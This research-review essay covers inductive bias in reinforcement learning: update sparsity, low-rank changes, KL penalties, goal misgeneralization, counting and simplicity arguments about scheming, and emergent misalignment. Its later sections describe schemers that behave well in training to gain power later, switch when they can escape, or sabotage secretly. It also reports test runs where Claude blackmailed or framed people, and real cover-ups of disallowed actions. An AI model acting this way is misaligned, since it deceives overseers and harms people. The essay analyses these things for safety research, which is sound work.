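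Much of this comes from rounding. Language models usually run on weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.05, for example, can only change in steps of roughly 0.0002. A typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so it takes dozens of updates in the same direction before the stored value changes.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. The sizes of the weights and the learning rate alone predicted that rounding would hide 95% to 98% of the updates. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured a single run of a model with 30 billion weights in several formats:

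| Number format | Weights that change per update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| 16-bit with finer steps (FP16) | 2.4% |
| 16-bit bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision and got the same performance with no sparsity in the updates. So the updates are small but not really sparse. They are small partly because of the chosen learning rate. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable.

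Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding amplifies the sparsity, but argue that something else determines which weights visibly change. They approximated each weight matrix by its few strongest directions and called the weights that are largest in this approximation the principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. When five models were trained from the same base model on different data, many of the same positions changed. The overlap between two models (the positions that changed in both, divided by those that changed in either) was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. When the researchers rotated the coordinates inside some layers without changing the network's function, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level.

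Rounding could produce most of this pattern. Small weights are stored in finer steps, so smaller changes to them survive rounding, and models trained from the same base start with the same small weights. Rotating the coordinates changes the sizes of individual weights, which would also destroy the overlap. Zhu and colleagues reply that the training software accumulates updates in 32-bit precision, so rounding can't be the whole explanation. But if the accumulated change to a weight is still too small to survive rounding at the end of training, it doesn't appear in the published model.

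Their other evidence is harder to explain by rounding. Training only the principal half of the weights, with the rest frozen, gave the worst learning curve of the options they tried. Training only the small or non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, came close to normal training. The strongest directions of the matrices also rotated much less than under supervised fine-tuning, though any smaller update would rotate them less. Repeating the freezing experiment entirely in 32-bit precision would show how much of the effect is independent of rounding.

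### Different runs find different changes

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models that started from the same base model and were both trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. In nearly every layer, the changes in one model were at right angles to those in the other. If reinforcement learning found the one simplest change that solves a task, the changes in the two models should have been similar.

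This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, since two updates can change the same weights in unrelated directions. For example, the updates (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) change the same two weights, but their dot product is zero.

Averaging the weights of two supervised models produced a model that did better at school arithmetic than the two did on average, but averaging the weights of two models trained by reinforcement produced one that did worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that each reinforcement learning run develops a different shortcut through the network. The result is evidence against a unique simplest change to the weights, but the two models trained by reinforcement might still compute similar functions.

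### One useful direction, and many others

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, examined the rank of the changes. Earlier work had found that the strongest single direction of each matrix's change was enough for almost all of the improvement in reasoning, once scaled up to the size of the full change. Ye and colleagues built this into training on arithmetic puzzles:

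1. Train for ten steps.
2. In each matrix, keep only the strongest direction of the total change since the start.
3. Add that to the base model and continue.

The training reward was clearly lower than in normal training, but test accuracy was almost the same. Ye and colleagues call this "implicit reward overfitting", because the discarded directions raised the reward on the training questions without helping on new ones. The term may be too strong, since overfitting usually lowers test accuracy and normal training did not.

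The discarded directions were also useful. Removing them from a finished model with 32 billion weights lowered its score for following instructions from 53.4 to 46.7 and its score on a safety test from 86.6 to 82.2. Most of the total change lies outside the strongest direction, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues, who found full-rank changes under every training method. So the part of the update that improves mathematics may be simple by rank, but the update as a whole is not. Even a rank-one change to a matrix can switch on complicated behavior that the base model already contains.

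### Easily extracted features

Unlike these experiments, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether reinforcement learning prefers simple rules, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They used GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. The model had to continue film reviews, and was rewarded for a positive continuation if the prompt had a target feature and for a negative one otherwise. A second, spurious feature usually appeared along with the target, much like the colors of the digits in the supervised experiments on shortcuts.

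Each prompt has both features, neither, only the spurious one, or only the target. Training used equal numbers of prompts with both features and with neither, plus a share p of prompts with only the spurious feature. At p = 0, the two features always appear together, so a policy that follows either one earns the full reward.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers measured how easily the model could extract each feature. They used a description length like that of Marty and colleagues, in which a feature that is quick to learn takes few bits. The last column gives the share p at which the final policy handled prompts with only the spurious feature well:

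| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for target | Bits for spurious | Share p needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | 0 |
| The word "film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 0.01 |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 0.05 |
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 907 | 171 | 0.5 |

The policy relied on the target feature without any evidence against the spurious one when the target was much easier to extract. When the target was much harder to extract, half of the training prompts had to contain evidence against the spurious feature, and even then the policy didn't learn to count spaces. It seems to have learned to write negative continuations for every prompt, which earned a low reward when the target was present.

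The result also held for a larger version of GPT-2, for a second task about toxic text, and for a small transformer that generated digits. But the researchers considered one pair of features at a time and left out runs that failed to learn a good policy. Training never included prompts with the target feature alone, and on those prompts more evidence helped consistently only in the rating task.

"Simple" here means easy for the pretrained model to detect. A dash at the start and an even number of spaces both have short descriptions, but one took more than five times as many bits as the other. It may therefore be hard to tell whether a language model prefers simple features or features that pretraining has already made available.

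More recent evidence is less direct. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features during short training runs. The features that grew with the reward mostly represented line breaks, formatting and the boundaries between reasoning steps. On two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose strongly under strict grading but only modestly under lenient grading, and the share of answers with the required tags also rose strongly. The model first learned to present answers in a form that the grader could read. This fits a preference for easy gains, but the study didn't test which of two equally rewarded rules a model would learn, and longer training may teach other things.

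### What a KL penalty allows

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that training maximizes

expected reward − β·KL(policy ‖ base model).

Keeping a policy near the base model is meant to stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection is weak when the base model is a predictor of human behavior. A good predictor is uncertain about what people will do, so it has to give some probability to things they would never do. Suppose it gives a probability of 1% to an action that humans never take. A policy that matches the predictor exactly will take that action 1% of the time, and its KL divergence is zero from the predictor but infinite from the humans.

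Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. One such hypothesis is "people behave as they always have until event E happens, and from then on they maximize the reward". If E has never happened, this fits the data as well as ordinary human behavior does, and its program is only slightly longer. After E, a policy that nearly maximizes the reward therefore has a KL from the predictor, in bits, of at most about

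bits to describe the reward + bits to describe E + bits to set the target score + a constant.

If these add up to 30 bits, a penalty that tolerates 30 bits of divergence allows the policy, no matter how long it acts. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly. A preference for short descriptions usually helps prediction, but here it makes the penalty less safe.

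They illustrated the problem with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent built on it played a teacher, the unmodified model played a student, and the agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a strict limit on its total KL divergence from the base model in each conversation, rather than a penalty. With a limit of 20 nats (about 29 bits), it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. Most of the divergence came in the agent's first few replies, because the base model itself predicts more silence once a conversation contains several silent replies.

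An automated judge preferred the base model's teaching to this agent's in 89% of comparisons, and found the base model's teaching more complex or less predictable in 96%. The silence did not lessen in longer conversations, so a small KL divergence per word is little reassurance when a conversation is long.

The agent stayed within a limited distance of the base model but still learned a very simple, unwanted policy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this supports only part of their argument. The experiment showed that training can redirect a predictor towards simple behavior with only a small KL divergence, but it didn't show that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general. The theorem proves that such policies exist within the limit, but it doesn't prove that training will find them.

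They propose measuring the policy's distance from a more cautious predictor. This predictor gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and asks a human for help when the hypotheses disagree. If the true description of the humans is among the plausible hypotheses, a policy close to this predictor is at least as close to the humans. But they had no practical way to train such a predictor at the time.

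## Tests and arguments about which goal an agent learns

If several goals earn the same reward in training, as "get the coin" and "get to the top-right corner" do in the three-by-three grid, inductive bias determines which one an agent learns to pursue. This matters for safety because an agent with the wrong goal can be worse than an incompetent one. It keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them to pursue a goal nobody wanted, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

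### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, which uses the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

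An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that just moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it.

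A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failures by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. A different paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins everywhere. Mazes needed more variety, because agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going there until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region.

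### How rare the exceptions can be

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how often training has to contradict the wrong goal, which they call the proxy. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the intended goal.

Suppose that 1% of levels are distinguishing, and that pursuing the proxy loses 80% of the available reward on each of them. The average loss is then only 0.8%, so training that stops within 1% of the best possible return may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. Their first theorem generalizes this example by proving that such a policy exists. It doesn't model inductive bias, so it doesn't establish whether training will find that policy.

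They then trained agents in three kinds of maze, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%:

| Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed to learn the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish, which usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

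The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

By the free energy formula, rare exceptions should delay the switch to the intended goal without preventing it. Suppose the policy for the intended goal has an LLC 200 higher than the proxy's, and the proxy loses half the reward on distinguishing levels. The idealized learner would switch after about 43,000 episodes if 10% of levels were distinguishing, and after about 530,000 if 1% were. Much longer training made the agents slightly more robust in the dish maze. Policy gradient also has trouble switching because an agent that always heads for the corner seldom reaches cheese anywhere else, so it gets few rewards that would change its behavior.

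As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training more on levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the example above, the proxy's regret on a distinguishing level is 0.8 no matter how rare such levels are. They prove in their second theorem that a policy whose worst-case regret is nearly as low as possible also does nearly as well as possible on any mixture of levels.

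In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best version, which calculated the highest possible return exactly, worked in all three mazes even at 0.001%. A more practical version, which estimated the highest possible return from the best return so far, failed in the maze with keys and chests. Agents rarely achieved a high return on the distinguishing levels there, so it underestimated how much better they could do.

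### Simpler, or just easier to learn

In CoinRun, the proxy looks simpler. "Keep going right" is a shorter rule than "find the coin and go to it", and less sensitive, since moving the coin doesn't change the action. In a maze the difference is smaller, because the agent has to find a route either way, and heading for the corner only saves it from locating the cheese. In Elliott and colleagues' mouse experiment, the corner-seeking policy also had a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) than the cheese-seeking one.

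Other cases don't fit a preference for short descriptions. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" are equally short, but the agent can detect color from a single pixel, while it must compare several to recognize a line. Likewise, "go to the dish" is no shorter than "go to the cheese".

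In the keys-and-chests experiment, the proxy of collecting keys may have been easier to learn because it was useful so often. The agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where every key could open a chest. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn a proxy because it involves simpler features or because it gives more frequent signs of progress. Their experiments don't separate these explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to measure beforehand how easily the network learns each feature, as Marty and colleagues did for digits and Cruz and colleagues did for text.

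The CoinRun agent may not have had a single goal, because its policy and value network learned different proxies from the same training levels. The value network gave high values to the end of the level, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, although an agent pursuing what its value network rated highly should have stopped just before the wall, where the estimates were highest.

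### Why scheming might be simple

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, such as making paperclips or collecting gold. If training favors simple models, it could therefore produce a schemer with a very simple goal rather than an honest model, which needs the possibly complicated goal its developers intended.

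Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives a detailed version of this argument. It divides a model into knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal, and assumes that the first two are about equally complex in every model that does well. The comparison then depends on the goal and on the reasoning needed to get from it to good behavior:

| Type of model | What the goal part contains | Extra reasoning |
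|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | A full copy of the intended goal | None |
| Corrigibly aligned | A pointer to the intended goal in the model's knowledge | Looking up the goal |
| Deceptively aligned | Any long-term goal, possibly a very short one | Working out that good behavior in training serves that goal |

Hubinger concluded that simplicity favors the deceptive model, while a preference for fast computation favors the other two. In the discussion of the talk, Hubinger estimated a 70% chance that scaling up language modeling indefinitely would eventually produce deceptive models, and a 90% chance for reinforcement learning in complex environments, but asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

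Robert Kirk objected in the same discussion that a deceptive model also has to know the intended goal to pretend to pursue it, so it must have some way of referring to that goal. An aligned model could use the same reference as its own goal, which leaves the deceptive model with little or no advantage.

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate how many weights a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose that a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights. Leaving one out would save a millionth of the network, but a schemer that needs to fake honesty still has to represent it, so it can save only on the pointer that picks out which concept is its goal. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer needs about 50 bits, so even at one weight per bit the schemer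 saves at most 50 weights out of a trillion.

Carlsmith concludes that a schemer's extra reasoning probably matters more than its saving in weights. If the network can perform 10,000 steps in sequence and deciding to play along takes ten of them, scheming uses 0.1% of the available computation, while it saves at most 0.0001% of the weights. Checking whether it is safe to act, or secretly sabotaging work without getting caught, would take still more reasoning. But Carlsmith also thinks both effects could be too small to matter compared with details such as when training stops.

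The significance of saving 50 weights depends on how training selects for simplicity. If simplicity matters only because it frees weights for other uses, then saving 50 out of a trillion is negligible. But in the small networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, a function's prior probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. By that rule, a saving of 50 bits would make the schemer about 10¹⁵ times as probable, however large the network is.

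This factor applies only if the two models perform equally well. With a billion training examples, an average loss one millionth higher makes a model e¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable to a Bayesian learner, which far outweighs the 50 bits. So the comparison depends on whether the schemer's extra reasoning makes it even slightly worse at its task, which nobody knows. Trained networks also don't follow the Bayesian formula exactly.

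Carlsmith also points out that if training searched for the simplest possible long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, just because hydrogen is simple to specify. That seems unlikely. If concepts that come up often in training are easier to turn into goals, the intended goal benefits too. Cruz and colleagues' results on GPT-2 are consistent with this, because the features that were simple for the model were the ones it could already detect easily.

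### What can we learn from counting goals?

The counting argument for scheming does not account for simplicity. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) gives the general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to scheming, the argument is that we should expect schemers because far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behavior.

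Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them give wrong answers on new sums, yet trained networks do generalize. Belrose and Pope conclude that one can't assume every possibility is equally likely, and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

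In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and others defended a corrected argument that counts settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this version doesn't imply that networks fail to generalize. The sampling experiments support the correction, since random networks that fitted a few training images also did much better than chance on new ones. But applying the argument to scheming would require showing that schemers take up more of the weight space than honest models with the same performance. No one has measured this, so the corrected argument doesn't yet give a probability of scheming either.

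One commenter pointed out that CoinRun also counts against the simple version. When the coin's position was random in 2% of 100,000 training levels, an agent could have memorized those 2,000 levels and run right in all the others. Training produced an agent that goes to the coin instead, even though countless memorizing policies were possible. Another commenter replied that CoinRun agents are too limited to scheme, whereas a model that understands its training could behave well with almost any long-term goal, so counterexamples in training wouldn't rule out bad goals the way they ruled out "go right".

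Belrose and Pope apply a similar parody to the simplicity argument. In their parody, a network could memorize its training data and give a constant answer everywhere else, which sounds simpler than generalizing. But its description length is greater, because storing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition. A schemer can work out the right answers instead of storing them, so the parody doesn't address the original argument.

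They also argue that networks prefer low-frequency functions, whereas a schemer must change its behavior suddenly when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This is some evidence against scheming, but a rare switch adds very little to average sensitivity. For example, if a function of ten bits is 1 only when all ten bits are 1, changing a randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the answer only 0.2% of the time, compared with 100% for parity. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues about behavior that changes after some event E showed that the switch needn't have a long description either. Never switching is still simpler by both measures, and the reward in training doesn't directly favor adding a switch.

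Belrose and Pope question the "goal part" that Hubinger's comparison relies on. They think a network is more likely to learn many habits that depend on the situation, which people may then describe as a goal. The CoinRun agent is a small example, since its policy and value network pointed to different destinations. If goals are summaries of behavior, we can't learn much about what training finds by comparing the lengths of possible goals. The length of the whole policy would be more relevant, but nobody knows how to calculate it for a large model.

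### Narrow and general solutions in language models

Researchers can use fine-tuning to test which rule a model learns when a narrow and a general rule both fit the data. If the training examples all contain insecure code, the model could learn "write insecure code when someone asks for code" or "cause harm". The second rule is shorter because it has no condition. In experiments since 2025, fine-tuning on narrow harmful data has often made models misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), this can happen even when training makes only a rank-one change to the model.

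*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites a paper whose title states its conclusion, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. If that is right, models learn the general rule more readily than the narrow one, as a preference for short descriptions would predict.

But these models may not learn the general rule. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on minor details of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, mostly because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the quick fix no longer worked as before, and they could switch models between good and bad behavior repeatedly. So the models may have partly learned to associate answer length with behavior, which is also a simple rule but is unrelated to harm. *Not All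 Misalignment Is Alike* adds that researchers still disagree about why the models generalize so broadly, and that measured rates of misalignment change a lot when different judges score the same answers.

Training on good behavior doesn't automatically generalize either. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different kinds of data:

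| Training data added | Tokens | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that include ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on plain refusals hardly helped, even though the training situations were very similar to the test. Adding reasons worked much better, but the models trained on test-like dilemmas still didn't improve on separate audits of their behavior. The model trained to give advice did best on those audits, although in its training data the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma.

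One explanation is that a rule such as "refuse in this kind of story" is enough to predict the refusals, whereas predicting good explanations and advice requires the principles behind them. But the quality of the advice data also mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to match its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The data therefore differed in quality as well as in what rule would fit it, so the experiment doesn't isolate simplicity as the cause.

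Earlier training can also change which rule a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values, which a fixed preference for short descriptions can't explain.

Such effects don't always last. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with high-quality examples, still helped after further reinforcement learning, though that reinforcement learning was also meant to make the model harmless. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests,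 training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI made no substantial difference.

Kutasov and colleagues found their best dataset by testing many, rather than by using a measure of simplicity to predict which rule the model would learn. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic needs to study the inner workings of its models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Lindsey also reported notable cases of unwanted behavior by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.
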